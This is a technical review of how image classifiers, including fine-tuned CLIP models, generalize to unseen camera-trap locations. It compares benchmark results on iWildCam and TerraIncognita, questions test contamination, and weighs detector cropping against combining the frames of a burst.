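*Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) reran several methods with five seeds. Standard training scored a macro F1 of 11.2, and IRM scored 6.2. EQRM and RDM, two newer methods that also try to equalize performance across domains, scored 10.5 and 9.0. ARM-CML, which adapts its predictions using other unlabelled test images, scored highest at 14.7. The standard-training score is barely a third of the usual one, so the set-up must have been much weaker, and the ranking may not apply to well-trained models.

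### DomainBed's test with four cameras

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that uneven tuning explained many published gains. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), they built DomainBed to compare standard training with eight other methods on seven image datasets. All methods used the same network for a given dataset and, on photographs, the same random crops, flips and colour changes. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test domain, then repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

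One of the datasets, TerraIncognita, uses pictures from four locations in the 2018 Southwest collection. A network is trained on three locations and tested on the fourth, and the reported accuracy is the average over the four choices of test location.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared three ways of choosing the best settings. The simplest tests the model on images held back from the training cameras. The second leaves out each training camera in turn and tests the model on that camera's images. The third uses labelled images from the test camera, which a team at a new site would not have.

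| Method | Settings chosen on training cameras | Settings chosen by leaving out a training camera | Settings chosen on the test camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 47.2% | 46.2% | 52.7% |
| CORAL | 46.4% | 48.1% | 52.6% |
| IRM | 47.9% | 44.0% | 50.9% |
| Group DRO | 47.0% | 42.5% | 53.1% |
| Mixup across cameras | 48.9% | 46.1% | 52.9% |
| MMD | 49.3% | 46.3% | 52.7% |
| DANN | 48.4% | 45.7% | 51.6% |

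Like CORAL, MMD matches the distributions of features, but it measures the distance between them differently. DANN works like CDAN, except that its second network does not receive the species prediction.

A different method leads in each column, and none beats standard training by more than about two points. MMD's lead of 2.1 points in the first column has a standard error of about 1.5. Using the test camera instead of the training cameras to choose standard training's settings added 5.5 points, so the choice of settings mattered more than the choice of method. Averaged across all seven datasets, no method beat standard training by more than one point, however the researchers chose the settings.

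Later papers that used DomainBed give quite different scores for the same methods on TerraIncognita. The first column below repeats the results with settings chosen on the training cameras.

| Method | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | Scores listed in *SWAD* | Rerun in *Bayesian Domain Invariant Learning* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 47.2% | 46.1% and 47.8% | 41.7% |
| CORAL | 46.4% | 47.7% | – |
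| IRM | 47.9% | 47.6% | 32.2% |
| Group DRO | 47.0% | 43.2% | 34.8% |
| MMD | 49.3% | 42.2% | 33.1% |

The middle column comes from *SWAD* (2021), which gives two results for standard training. The last column comes from *Bayesian Domain Invariant Learning via Posterior Generalization of Parameter Distributions* (2023). MMD went from first place in 2020 to last among these methods in *SWAD*'s list. Scores for standard training vary by six points between papers, so a new method's two-point lead means little unless the same team ran both methods under the same conditions. Fish also scored lower than standard training on this dataset, with 45.1% in its own paper against 47.2% for standard training.

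The choice of test camera matters even more. In one of the two *SWAD* results, accuracy with standard training was 56.9% at the easiest location and 35.7% at the hardest. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, from 2026, reports almost the same range, from 57.9% to 37.6%. An average over four cameras that differ this much is weak evidence of how a method would rank at a fifth.

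### Adding images without labels

Most projects have far more pictures than people can label, so another approach is to train on the unlabelled ones too. This was the main purpose of the images from 3,215 extra cameras in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*. None of these images came from the validation or test cameras. Sagawa and colleagues compared six ways of using them without their labels:

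- Pseudo-Label lets the network label the new images itself during training, then treats its answers as correct. It updates these answers, called pseudo-labels, with every batch.
- FixMatch also does this, but obtains the label from a lightly altered version of an image and trains the network to give the same answer for a heavily altered version.
- Noisy Student first trains a "teacher" network fully on the labelled images. The teacher labels the new images, and a "student" network trains on both groups with heavy alterations. The student can then become the next teacher.
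- DANN trains a second network to tell labelled images from unlabelled ones by their features, while the classifier learns features that prevent this.
- CORAL matches the means and covariances of the features between the labelled and unlabelled images.
- SwAV first learns features from the new images without any species labels, by grouping images and requiring altered versions of the same image to fall into the same group. The researchers then fine-tune the network on the labelled images.

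All six used random alterations of the training images, so the fair comparison is standard training with the same alterations.

| Method | ID macro F1 | OOD macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 47.0 ± 1.4 | 32.2 ± 1.2 |
| Noisy Student | 47.5 ± 0.9 | 32.1 ± 0.7 |
| DANN | 48.5 ± 2.8 | 31.9 ± 1.4 |
| FixMatch | 46.3 ± 0.5 | 31.0 ± 1.3 |
| Pseudo-Label | 47.3 ± 0.4 | 30.3 ± 0.4 |
| SwAV | 47.3 ± 1.4 | 29.0 ± 2.0 |
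| CORAL | 40.5 ± 1.4 | 27.9 ± 0.4 |
| Standard training with the hidden labels restored | 54.6 ± 1.5 | 44.0 ± 2.3 |

None of the six methods beat standard training at unseen cameras. Training on the new images with their true labels did improve performance, so the images contained useful information.

Pseudo-labels depend on the classifier's accuracy at new cameras, where it performs badly. If a teacher model labelled all the new images with 72% accuracy, roughly its level at unseen cameras, about 230,000 labels would be wrong. Keeping only confident predictions removes some of these errors, but not high-confidence ones like those in the Southwest study. A student model trained on such labels repeats the teacher's mistakes. Rare species benefit least, because a classifier that seldom recognizes them at a new camera produces few correct pseudo-labels for them.

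Sagawa and colleagues offer a similar explanation. The original tests of FixMatch used labelled and unlabelled images from the same source, whereas on iWildCam they come from different cameras. They also suspect that updating pseudo-labels frequently can do harm, because Noisy Student, which updates them much less often, did better than FixMatch on all three of their image-classification datasets.

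The programs seem to work, since all of the methods except CORAL beat standard training on a common test that involves training on photographs and testing on sketches. With unlabelled slides from the test hospital, SwAV raised accuracy on the tumour dataset from 82.0% to 91.4%, and Noisy Student raised it to 86.7%. The iWildCam experiment had no unlabelled images from the test cameras, so it cannot show whether training on unlabelled images from a new site would help.

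Okapi, a method from 2022, has done somewhat better. It matches images from different domains that have similar features and trains the network to treat each pair alike. Wizwand lists its OOD macro F1 as 36.1, compared with 35.2 for a new run of FixMatch and 33.3 for a new run of standard training. FixMatch beat standard training by 1.9 points here but scored 1.2 points below it in the earlier study, so its value seems to depend on how people train with it. Okapi's gain of 2.8 points over standard training is among the larger ones for methods of this kind, but Wizwand lists no spread for these scores. Copy-Paste, which changes the backgrounds of labelled images, reached 36.5 without any unlabelled images. The fully labelled model is still eight points ahead of Okapi.

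### Were these fair tests?

The first IRM test used poor settings, but other comparisons gave every method the same number of tuning runs and still found no clear winner. Standard training also improves with care. Its scores in later runs (33.3) and with RandAugment are both higher than CORAL's original 32.8. More tuning would not necessarily favour the new methods, since Irie and colleagues found that validation scores on iWildCam predict test scores only weakly. Methods with an extra penalty have one more setting to choose using those scores.

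Another reply is that the benchmarks don't suit the methods well. CORAL was designed for cases where unlabelled images from the test domain are available, and Group DRO is meant for groups that already appear in the training data. In a WILDS test of detecting toxic online comments equally well for every demographic group, Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 56% to 70%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also questioned some of their own datasets, such as one that requires a network trained on photographs to classify cartoons. But new camera-trap sites are a real problem that domain-generalization methods are supposed to solve, so poor results there matter even if the methods work elsewhere.

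There is less agreement on whether the number of cameras causes these methods to fail. TerraIncognita has only three training cameras, so many background details can match at all three by chance, and a method that looks for stable patterns may still learn the background. iWildCam has 243 training cameras, and *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* attributes the failures there to the dataset's large number of domains.

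The paper's experiment with artificial images suggests another explanation. The task was to tell squares from ovals when each training domain gave the two shapes different colours. With ten domains, Fish got more than 90% right on new colour combinations, while standard training did no better than chance. With 40 or more domains, standard training also reached 95%, because the model could no longer rely on memorizing the colours. Special methods may therefore add little when there are many training domains.

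Many iWildCam species, however, were recorded by only a few of the 243 cameras. A method that compares cameras can learn little about a species that only one or two of them recorded.

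## Do large pretrained models do better at unseen cameras?

Large pretrained models do much better at unseen cameras. The WILDS baseline, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, had a macro F1 of 31.0 at unseen cameras. By January 2024, a version of CLIP, a much larger model pretrained on captioned web images, had reached 52.0. But larger models improved nearly as much at seen cameras, so most of the gap between seen and unseen cameras remains.

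*Finetune like you pretrain* (Goyal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compared its method, FLYP, with the top four entries on the WILDS leaderboard in late 2022. *AutoFT* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) later beat every entry on the leaderboard. The table also includes the original baseline.

| Method | Network | ID macro F1 | OOD macro F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, original baseline | ResNet-50 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
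| ABSGD | ResNet-50 | 47.5 | 33.0 | 14.5 |
| Standard training | PNASNet | 52.8 | 38.5 | 14.3 |
| Standard training | CLIP ViT-L | 55.8 | 41.4 | 14.4 |
| Model soup | CLIP ViT-L | 57.6 | 43.3 | 14.3 |
| FLYP with weight averaging | CLIP ViT-L, larger images | 59.9 | 46.0 | 13.9 |
| AutoFT with weight averaging | CLIP ViT-L, larger images | 63.5 | 52.0 | 11.5 |

FLYP's ID score is 12.9 points higher than the baseline's and its OOD score is 15.0 points higher, so the gap between them is only 2.1 points smaller. FLYP also scores more than seven points higher than PNASNet on both measures, with almost the same gap. AutoFT narrows the gap further, but its gap is only 4.5 points smaller than the baseline's, while its OOD score is 21 points higher.

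None of the 2025 and 2026 papers discussed below reports an OOD score above 52.0. Most of their experiments use smaller versions of CLIP, so they don't test how high a current model could score.

### How CLIP matches pictures with words

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, called a vector, of length 1. The dot product of a picture's vector and a caption's vector measures how well the two match. Pretraining repeats four steps:

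1. Take a batch of $B$ pictures with their captions.
2. Compute the vector $u_i$ of each picture and the vector $v_i$ of each caption.
3. Convert each picture's dot products with all the captions into probabilities, and each caption's dot products with all the pictures likewise.
4. Adjust both encoders to make the true pairs more probable.

The loss for a batch is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right]$$

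where $\tau$ sets how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. Suppose a batch has three captions, and a zebra picture's dot products with them, divided by $\tau$, are 5 for its own caption and 3 and 2 for the others. The probability of the right caption is $e^5/(e^5+e^3+e^2)$, or 0.84, and the picture adds 0.17 to the loss. This kind of loss is called contrastive, because it compares each true pair with mismatched ones.

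After pretraining, CLIP can classify pictures without any training on the task, which is called zero-shot classification. The user puts each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a zebra", and CLIP computes a vector for each phrase. It then picks the class whose vector is most similar to the picture's vector.

The best entries use vision transformers (ViTs) as image encoders. These networks divide a picture into square patches and compute how the patches relate to each other. ViT-B/16 is a mid-sized version with patches 16 pixels wide, and ViT-L/14 is a large version with patches 14 pixels wide.

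### Why CLIP does so badly without fine-tuning

With ViT-B/16, Goyal and colleagues measured a zero-shot macro F1 of only 8.7 at seen cameras and 11.0 at unseen ones. *Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Domain Generalization* (2023) also found that zero-shot CLIP could not match trained vision models on WILDS datasets.

Empty images explain part of the failure. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Yuan, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports that CLIP's zero-shot accuracy at unseen cameras is about 15% with both ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. About a third of iWildCam's images are empty, so a program that always answered "empty" would be right about twice as often. If the paper's test set has a similar share of empty images, CLIP must have labeled more than half of the empty images as animals. This is not surprising, since CLIP learned from captions, which seldom mention that an animal is missing.

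The pretraining data probably also contains few pictures like those from camera traps. People usually post captioned photographs that show the animal well, whereas a camera trap may record a grey flank behind a bush. Captions naming some of the rarer species must be scarce too. None of these papers measures how much each difficulty contributes.

CLIP's image encoder can still be useful for camera traps despite the low score. Goyal and colleagues left the encoder unchanged and trained only a new last layer on iWildCam's labels, a procedure called linear probing. The scores rose to 44.5 ID and 31.1 OOD, so CLIP with one trained layer did as well at unseen cameras as the baseline ResNet-50 with all its layers trained. The encoder's features must already have separated many of the species, and much of the difficulty was in matching those features to the species' names.

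Zero-shot scores also offer weak evidence that pictures from the unseen cameras are not much harder to classify. The zero-shot ViT-B/16 model uses no training labels from either group of cameras, and it scored 2.3 points higher at the unseen ones. The evidence is weak because the scores are very low, the two test sets contain different species, and two smaller versions of CLIP in the tests by Yuan and colleagues had a slightly lower F1 at the unseen cameras.

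### Ordinary fine-tuning and weight averaging

Ordinary fine-tuning uses the class-name vectors as the starting weights of a new last layer and then drops the text encoder. Training adjusts this layer and the image encoder to make the correct labels more probable. On iWildCam, this raised ViT-B/16's scores to 48.1 ID and 35.0 OOD.

Fine-tuning a model on one dataset often lowers its accuracy on others. When Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned the same CLIP model on ImageNet, its accuracy on ImageNet itself rose from 68.3% to 81.4%, but its average accuracy on five shifted versions of the dataset fell from 58.7% to 54.8%. A common explanation is that fine-tuning overwrites general features the model learned in pretraining, so many researchers have looked for ways to keep the fine-tuned model close to the original.

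Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed a simple one called WiSE-FT. It keeps a copy of the original weights $\theta_0$, fine-tunes the model to get $\theta_1$, and averages the two:

$$\theta=\alpha\,\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0$$

If a weight changed from 0.20 to 0.60 during fine-tuning and $\alpha$ is 0.8, its averaged value is 0.52. The result is one network of the same size, so it takes no more compute to run. On the shifted ImageNet datasets, averaging raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 54.8% to 61.3%, which is also higher than the zero-shot model's accuracy.

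On iWildCam, averaging the weights of an ordinarily fine-tuned model with those of the original CLIP model did not improve the OOD score, which stayed at 35.0. Goyal and colleagues chose the mixing weight $\alpha$ by the score on ID validation images. The original model probably has little to contribute because it scores 11.0 at unseen cameras. A method that protects what CLIP already does well can help on ImageNet, where zero-shot CLIP is strong, and still be a poor fit for camera traps.

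A model soup averages many fine-tuned models together. *Model soups* (2022) reports that models fine-tuned from the same starting point with different settings often remain close enough for their average to work better than any one of them. In the "greedy" version, the researcher ranks the models by validation score, starts with the best, and adds the others in turn, keeping each one only if the average does not get worse. The soup on the WILDS leaderboard combined more than 70 models and so took much more computing than the single CLIP model with standard training, but it scored 43.3 at unseen cameras, only 1.9 points higher.

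### Fine-tuning with the loss used in pretraining

FLYP, short for "finetune like you pretrain", keeps both encoders and the contrastive loss. For each batch of labelled pictures, it works as follows:

1. Turn each label into a caption, such as "a photo of an impala".
2. Compute the vectors of the pictures and the captions.
3. Adjust both encoders with the same loss as in pretraining.

At a new site, the model classifies pictures by comparing them with the class names, exactly as in the zero-shot case.

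The loss has an obvious flaw on camera-trap data. About 37% of the training images are empty, so in a batch of 256, the size Goyal and colleagues used, about 95 captions describe an empty scene. For each of those images, the loss counts the other 94 captions as wrong. Goyal and colleagues tried to stop the loss from penalising matching captions on the tumour dataset, where the problem is worse because there are only two classes, but accuracy fell by 1.3 points. They concluded that exactly matching the pretraining procedure matters in itself, though they could not explain why.

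| Fine-tuning of CLIP ViT-B/16 | ID macro F1 | OOD macro F1 | OOD with weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 44.5 | 31.1 | 31.7 |
| Ordinary | 48.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| Last layer first, then everything (LP-FT) | 49.7 | 34.7 | 35.7 |
| FLYP | 52.2 | 35.6 | 37.1 |

FLYP clearly helped at seen cameras, where it gained 4.1 points over ordinary fine-tuning. At unseen cameras it gained 0.6 points, which is within the 1.2-point margin of its 95% confidence interval. With weight averaging, the advantage at unseen cameras grew to 2.1 points, so combining the two methods may work better than using either alone.

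Two further experiments on iWildCam each changed one part of FLYP. Replacing the contrastive loss with the usual classification loss, while still training both encoders, lowered the ID score by 2 points and the OOD score by 0.6. Freezing the text encoder lowered the ID score by 2.5 points and the OOD score by 1.3. Both parts seem to help, but again mostly at seen cameras.

FLYP's lead over the model soup on the leaderboard is harder to interpret, because FLYP used pictures 336 pixels wide and the soup's entry lists only the ordinary ViT-L. ViT-L/14 divides a picture 224 pixels wide, the usual size for CLIP, into 256 patches, and a picture 336 pixels wide into 576. At the larger size, an animal a tenth as wide as the picture is 34 pixels wide instead of 22, which should help with distant animals. In the logit attribution matching experiments, switching from the ordinary ViT-L/14 to the 336-pixel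 version raised the OOD score of plain fine-tuning by 2.6 points, about as much as FLYP's lead over the soup.

The choice of network matters more than the choice of fine-tuning method. Moving from ViT-B/16 to the 336-pixel ViT-L/14 raised the OOD score of FLYP with weight averaging from 37.1 to 46.0. On ViT-B/16, the scores of ordinary fine-tuning, LP-FT and FLYP with weight averaging are within about two points of one another.

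### Letting other cameras choose the loss

AutoFT lets a search program design the loss. The loss is a weighted sum of nine terms, including the usual classification loss, the contrastive loss from FLYP and a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. The search has four steps:

1. Choose a weight for each term, along with a learning rate, a weight decay and a random seed.
2. Fine-tune CLIP for ten steps with these settings.
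3. Score the result on 1,000 labelled images from the OOD validation cameras.
4. Repeat this 500 times, concentrating on settings similar to the best so far, and then fine-tune fully with the winner.

On ViT-B/16 without weight averaging, AutoFT scored 51.0 ID and 38.3 OOD. Its OOD score was 3.3 points above that of ordinary fine-tuning. When Choi and colleagues repeated the search using validation images from the training cameras, the ID score rose to 52.3, but the OOD score fell to 35.8, only 0.8 above ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the OOD benefit therefore came from checking each loss on cameras that had supplied no training images.

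This is encouraging for field teams, who could realistically supply a thousand labelled pictures from a few other cameras. Even 200 images gave an OOD score of 37.2, and 5,000 or 10,000 did no better than 1,000. The result also qualifies the finding by Irie and colleagues that validation scores on iWildCam predict test scores poorly. Validation scores may be too noisy to separate two versions of one model but still good enough to rule out a loss that works badly at new cameras.

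The search has to suit the task. A loss that AutoFT designed for satellite images scored 35.5 on iWildCam, hardly better than ordinary fine-tuning. When Choi and colleagues replaced their search program with random guessing on the same computing budget, the OOD score was 24.5.

AutoFT beat FLYP by 6.0 points on the 336-pixel ViT-L/14 with weight averaging. AutoFT chose its settings using the OOD validation cameras, which WILDS provides for that purpose. Goyal and colleagues had tuned FLYP on ID validation images alone, so part of AutoFT's lead may come from the extra information.

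### Staying close to the original model

Other methods restrict what fine-tuning may change. *StarFT* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) aims to stop CLIP from learning new shortcuts. The researchers had found that fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet with FLYP made it worse at recognizing water birds on land and land birds on water, which suggests that it relied more on backgrounds than before.

StarFT adds misleading details to the captions used in fine-tuning. A language model lists features that a classifier should ignore, such as background, texture and image resolution, and gives examples of each, such as "mountains" or "blurred". A caption might then become "a photo of a zebra in the mountains". A penalty keeps the way the model matches pictures to these altered captions close to that of the original CLIP. The penalty excludes captions that name the correct class, so the model can still learn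 about zebras while learning less about mountains. It can prevent new shortcuts but can't remove those already in the original CLIP, which relied on backgrounds to some extent in the Waterbirds test.

Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, restrict the image encoder directly. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes CLIP's vector for an image as a combination of a few features from a long list. For ViT-B/16, it uses 16 out of 2,048. Many features correspond to recognizable things, such as a ladder or red paint. The method, SAE-FT, adds this penalty to the usual loss:

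$$\lambda_1\lVert\Delta r-W\Delta s\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda_2}{p}\sum_{k:\,s_k^0=0}|s_k|$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the change in the image's vector since pretraining, $\Delta s$ is the change in the strengths of its features, and $W$ translates features back into vectors. The first term penalizes changes in the vector that the features cannot express. In the second term, $s_k^0$ and $s_k$ are the strengths of feature $k$ before and after fine-tuning, $p$ is the number of features, and the sum covers only features that were inactive in the original model. The second term lets fine-tuning strengthen a "ladder" feature in a picture that already had it, but penalizes adding features the original model did not find there.

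Morelli and colleagues compared these methods on ViT-B/16:

| Method | ID macro F1 | OOD macro F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 8.7 | 11.0 | −2.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 47.2 | 35.6 | 11.6 |
| WiSE-FT, even mix | 38.6 | 30.8 | 7.8 |
| WiSE-FT, best mix | 44.8 | 33.1 | 11.7 |
| FLYP | 48.5 | 36.6 | 11.9 |
| StarFT | 50.1 | 37.1 | 13.0 |
| Penalty on any change in the vector | 48.1 | 34.7 | 13.4 |
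| SAE-FT | 49.6 ± 0.2 | 38.1 ± 1.6 | 11.5 |

SAE-FT has the highest OOD score in the comparison, but it leads StarFT by 1.0 point and its score has a standard deviation of 1.6 over three runs, so another set of runs could easily reverse their order. The comparison leaves out AutoFT, which had scored 38.3 with the same network two years earlier.

Most of the figures for the competing methods come from Kim and colleagues, so the methods were not all run under the same conditions. Goyal and colleagues had reported 52.2 ID and 35.6 OOD for FLYP on ViT-B/16, compared with 48.5 and 36.6 here. The 3.7-point difference in FLYP's ID score is larger than the difference between any two of the leading methods.

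The comparison more strongly supports the idea that staying too close to the original CLIP hurts performance on camera traps. An even mix of original and fine-tuned weights lost almost five points at unseen cameras. The simple penalty on any change did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, although it came within 0.1 points of SAE-FT on the shifted ImageNet datasets. Morelli and colleagues' explanation, which also applies to weight averaging, is that the original model is weak on iWildCam and has to change more.

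### When accuracy shows no gap at all

Yuan and colleagues argue that fine-tuning should keep a model's outputs, rather than its weights or internal features, close to those of the pretrained model. They alter training images with RandAugment to imitate unfamiliar conditions. One penalty limits how far the fine-tuned model's outputs on the altered images differ from the pretrained model's. Another encourages the model to give the same prediction for an image before and after the alteration.

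| CLIP version and method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | ID macro F1 | OOD macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ordinary fine-tuning | 69.6% | 64.1% | 32.8 | 22.3 |
| ViT-B/16, both penalties | 81.1% | 78.3% | 51.7 | 39.3 |
| ViT-L/14, ordinary fine-tuning | 76.2% | 76.3% | 53.9 | 45.4 |
| ViT-L/14, both penalties | 77.4% | 77.8% | 55.1 | 43.4 |

The fine-tuned ViT-L/14 is as accurate at unseen cameras as at seen ones, but its macro F1 is 8.5 points lower at the unseen ones. Accuracy understates the drop, as it did for the original baseline. On ViT-L/14, the new method raised OOD accuracy by 1.5 points but lowered OOD macro F1 by 1.9, which suggests that it did worse on rare species.

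The large gains on ViT-B/16 are also doubtful because the ordinary fine-tuning they were measured against scored only 22.3 at unseen cameras, whereas Goyal and colleagues got 35.0 from the same version of CLIP. Much of the 17-point improvement may therefore come from poor settings in the comparison run.

The results also contain at least one impossible number. Yuan and colleagues report an ID macro F1 of 59.76 and an average recall of 30.47% for FLYP on a smaller model, ViT-B/32. Even with perfect precision for every class, that recall limits macro F1 to 46.7. The test set they describe has 60,029 images from 91 cameras, which is closer to the 2021 competition than to the WILDS version, which has 42,791 images from 48 cameras. These scores should not be ranked against the leaderboard.

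The choice of metric can also make small networks look nearly as good as large ones. *Efficient Mixture of Geographical Species for On Device Wildlife Monitoring* (2025) lists 76.2 for FLYP at both seen and unseen cameras. These figures are apparently accuracies, since FLYP's macro F1 scores were 59.9 at seen cameras and 46.0 at unseen ones. In the same comparison, a network small enough for a field device scored 69.1 and 67.7, with 2.9 million parameters to FLYP's 428 million. The small network is only 8.5 points behind FLYP at unseen cameras, but its macro F1 could be much further behind if it misses the rare species.

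### What matters in the pretraining data

CLIP differs from an ImageNet model in size, design, type of label and amount of data, so we can't tell from its higher scores which of these helped. Ramanujan and colleagues varied the pretraining data more systematically. They pretrained networks on ImageNet, iNaturalist photographs, images generated by Stable Diffusion, and computer-drawn fractals from FractalDB. They fine-tuned these networks on iWildCam and measured their effective robustness.

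The number of pretraining images mattered most, and the kind of images and labels mattered much less. For example, using a quarter of the ImageNet classes with four times as many images of each made no difference to robustness. This is surprising because training on more kinds of objects and scenes might be expected to prepare a model better for a new camera's surroundings.

Beyond some point, more pretraining data seems to stop improving scores at unseen cameras relative to scores at familiar ones. Fine-tuned CLIP models were pretrained on far more data than ImageNet models, yet both groups fall on the same line relating the two scores. This fits the leaderboard, where better models raised both scores but left most of the gap between them.

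A model that does better on ImageNet does not always do better on camera-trap images. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, fine-tuned networks on six practical tasks, one of which used camera-trap images. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from 57% to 83%. On several of the tasks, higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently bring better results. A stronger network can help a great deal, as PNASNet did when it beat the baseline ResNet-50 by 7.5 points on iWildCam. But in the 2019 competition, the small EfficientNet-B0 beat the much larger ResNet-101.

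Newer models may perform differently. Morelli and colleagues also fine-tuned SigLIP 2, a more recent model of the same type as CLIP, but tested it only on ImageNet and its shifted versions. Fergus compared two other recent models, DINOv2 and DINOv3, on British camera traps, but the cameras and species differ from those in iWildCam, so the results cannot be compared with iWildCam scores.

### Could the models have seen the test images before?

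A model pretrained on a large part of the web may have seen some of the test images. If so, its OOD score would overstate how well it does at unseen cameras. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so outsiders cannot search it for iWildCam pictures.

The evidence suggests that if CLIP saw the test images during pretraining, the effect was small. If it had learned them together with their species names, its zero-shot score should be well above the actual 11.0. If it had seen them without useful captions, it might still have become familiar with the scenes. That familiarity should help more at unseen cameras than at seen ones, because fine-tuning makes every model familiar with the seen ones. The fine-tuned CLIP models would then lie above the line for ImageNet models, and they do not.

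The risk is greater for models pretrained on wildlife archives. iWildCam's images come from the Wildlife Conservation Society, and a model whose developers collected every camera-trap image they could find may have trained on images from the test cameras, with the correct labels. Its iWildCam score would then be weak evidence of how accurate it is at a new site.

Researchers could check the case of CLIP more directly by using a version pretrained on LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. Goyal and colleagues also fine-tuned this version, but tested it only on ImageNet and its shifted versions. Researchers could search LAION for iWildCam's test pictures, fine-tune the LAION version on iWildCam, and compare its scores at cameras whose pictures do and do not appear in LAION.

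## Does it help to crop to the animal or use the camera's other images?

Cropping to the animal and using the camera's other images both usually help at unseen cameras. A detector can find the animal before a classifier names it, and other pictures from the same camera can make an unclear one easier to identify. Standard entries on the WILDS leaderboard classify each whole image by itself, without the information these methods use. The two methods differ in how soon a team could use them at a new site.

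| Method | Extra information | When it can start at a new camera |
|---|---|---|
| Crop to the animal | A detector trained on boxes from other collections | With the first picture |
| Combine predictions over a sequence | The other frames of the burst | With the first burst |
| Search a memory of other frames | Up to a month of unlabelled pictures from the camera | With the first burst, but it improves as pictures accumulate |
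| Adapt to a few images | Usually 12 to 24 unlabelled pictures from the camera | After those pictures arrive |
| Train with place, time and taxonomy | Coordinates, times and a family tree of species, for training only | With the first picture |

### Finding the animal before naming it

MegaDetector draws boxes around animals but doesn't identify their species. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) proposed using one such detector for every project and training a separate species classifier for each.

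A species classifier can fail in a new region because the backgrounds are unfamiliar or because the local species were not in its training data. The detector largely avoids the second problem because it only has to recognize that they are animals. It also has more varied examples to learn from, since an antelope in Tanzania and a raccoon in California both count as "animal". Finally, it needs less visual detail, so it may still work when poor light hides the markings that distinguish two antelope species but leaves the outline of a body visible. This fits the 2018 results, in which detectors lost much less performance at new sites than classifiers did.

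Beery and colleagues cite public camera-trap collections on lila.science as training data for MegaDetector but do not name them, so their paper does not show whether the detector was trained on pictures from the WILDS test cameras. The WILDS baselines do not use MegaDetector, so any such overlap would not affect them.

The pipeline has four steps:

1. Run the detector on every image and set aside those without a confident box.
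2. Crop the remaining images to their boxes.
3. Train a classifier on the crops, using species labels from the project.
4. Run both models on new images, and use their confidence to choose which ones people should check.

The detector processed 4.8 million images from six regions for the Idaho Department of Fish and Game in under three days, using sixteen machines with one graphics processor each. The project's owner estimated that this removed about 80% of the images from manual review. Beery and colleagues measured average precision of 0.885 to 0.988 across the regions, but they used species labels, which only record that an animal was present, so these scores don't test whether the boxes were in the right place. The detector did very well on snowy scenes, although its training data had no camera-trap images with snow.

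The detector's false alarms were mostly branches and rocks. The team reduced them by deleting boxes that stayed in the same position for many frames. This method requires a series of pictures from the camera, and it could delete the box around an animal that rests in one spot.

An animal the detector misses is harder to recover, because its picture is treated as empty and nobody checks it. Suppose the detector finds 90% of animals and the classifier correctly names 85% of the crops. The pipeline then identifies 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of the animals, and even a perfect classifier could not raise this above 90%. If the detector finds nearly all deer but only 60% of mice, recall for mice cannot exceed 60%, which may substantially lower macro F1.

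Lowering the detector's confidence threshold recovers some of these animals but also sends the classifier more crops of rocks and branches, so it needs a way to reject them. The leading competition entries instead kept a whole-image classifier as a fallback.

### How much do crops add?

Earlier evidence for cropping had weaknesses. The 2018 study used boxes drawn by people, and the competition entries usually changed several things at once. *To crop or not to crop* (Ahumada, Beery and colleagues, 2024) directly compared classifying whole images with classifying crops made by a detector that does not distinguish species. The global classifier SpeciesNet came out of this work.

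Adding the detector improved macro F1 by around 25% on a very large dataset with many rare species. If that gain is relative, as the wording suggests, a score of 40 would become 50. The improvement was similar on a large public dataset and a smaller public benchmark, so it does not depend on one collection.

Ahumada and colleagues also describe a classifier design that works well on both whole images and crops. Such a classifier could still classify an image in which the detector found nothing.

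The 25% figure measures how much cropping improves recognition, not how much it narrows the gap between seen and unseen cameras. In the 2018 study, cropping removed about half of the errors at both kinds of camera.

### Combining the frames of a burst

A sequence often includes one clear view of the animal among several poor ones. The simplest way to combine the frames is to classify each one and take a majority vote. Another is to average their probabilities. Suppose the animal is a deer, and a model gives "deer" probabilities of 0.95, 0.45 and 0.40 in three frames, with the rest going to "cow". A vote gives "cow" by two to one, but the average probability of "deer" is 0.60, so averaging gives the right answer.

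How much either method helps depends on whether the model makes different mistakes on different frames. If it had an independent 70% chance of classifying each frame correctly, a majority vote over three frames would be right 78.4% of the time. But frames taken a second apart share the same light and scenery and often show nearly the same pose. If the model makes the same mistake on all three, combining them doesn't correct it.

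The evidence for using the camera's other images is mixed. Using the most confident frame reduced errors at unseen cameras in the 2018 study, and averaging beat voting for the 2021 competition winners. However, in *Context R-CNN*, Beery, Wu and colleagues (2019) found no gain from a majority vote over three frames. Mean average precision (mAP), which scores both the boxes and their species labels, was 37.8 with the vote and 37.9 without it.

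Giving a burst a single label also causes errors when two species appear together or when the animal has left before the last frame. A biologist who needs counts must still find the individual animals in each frame.

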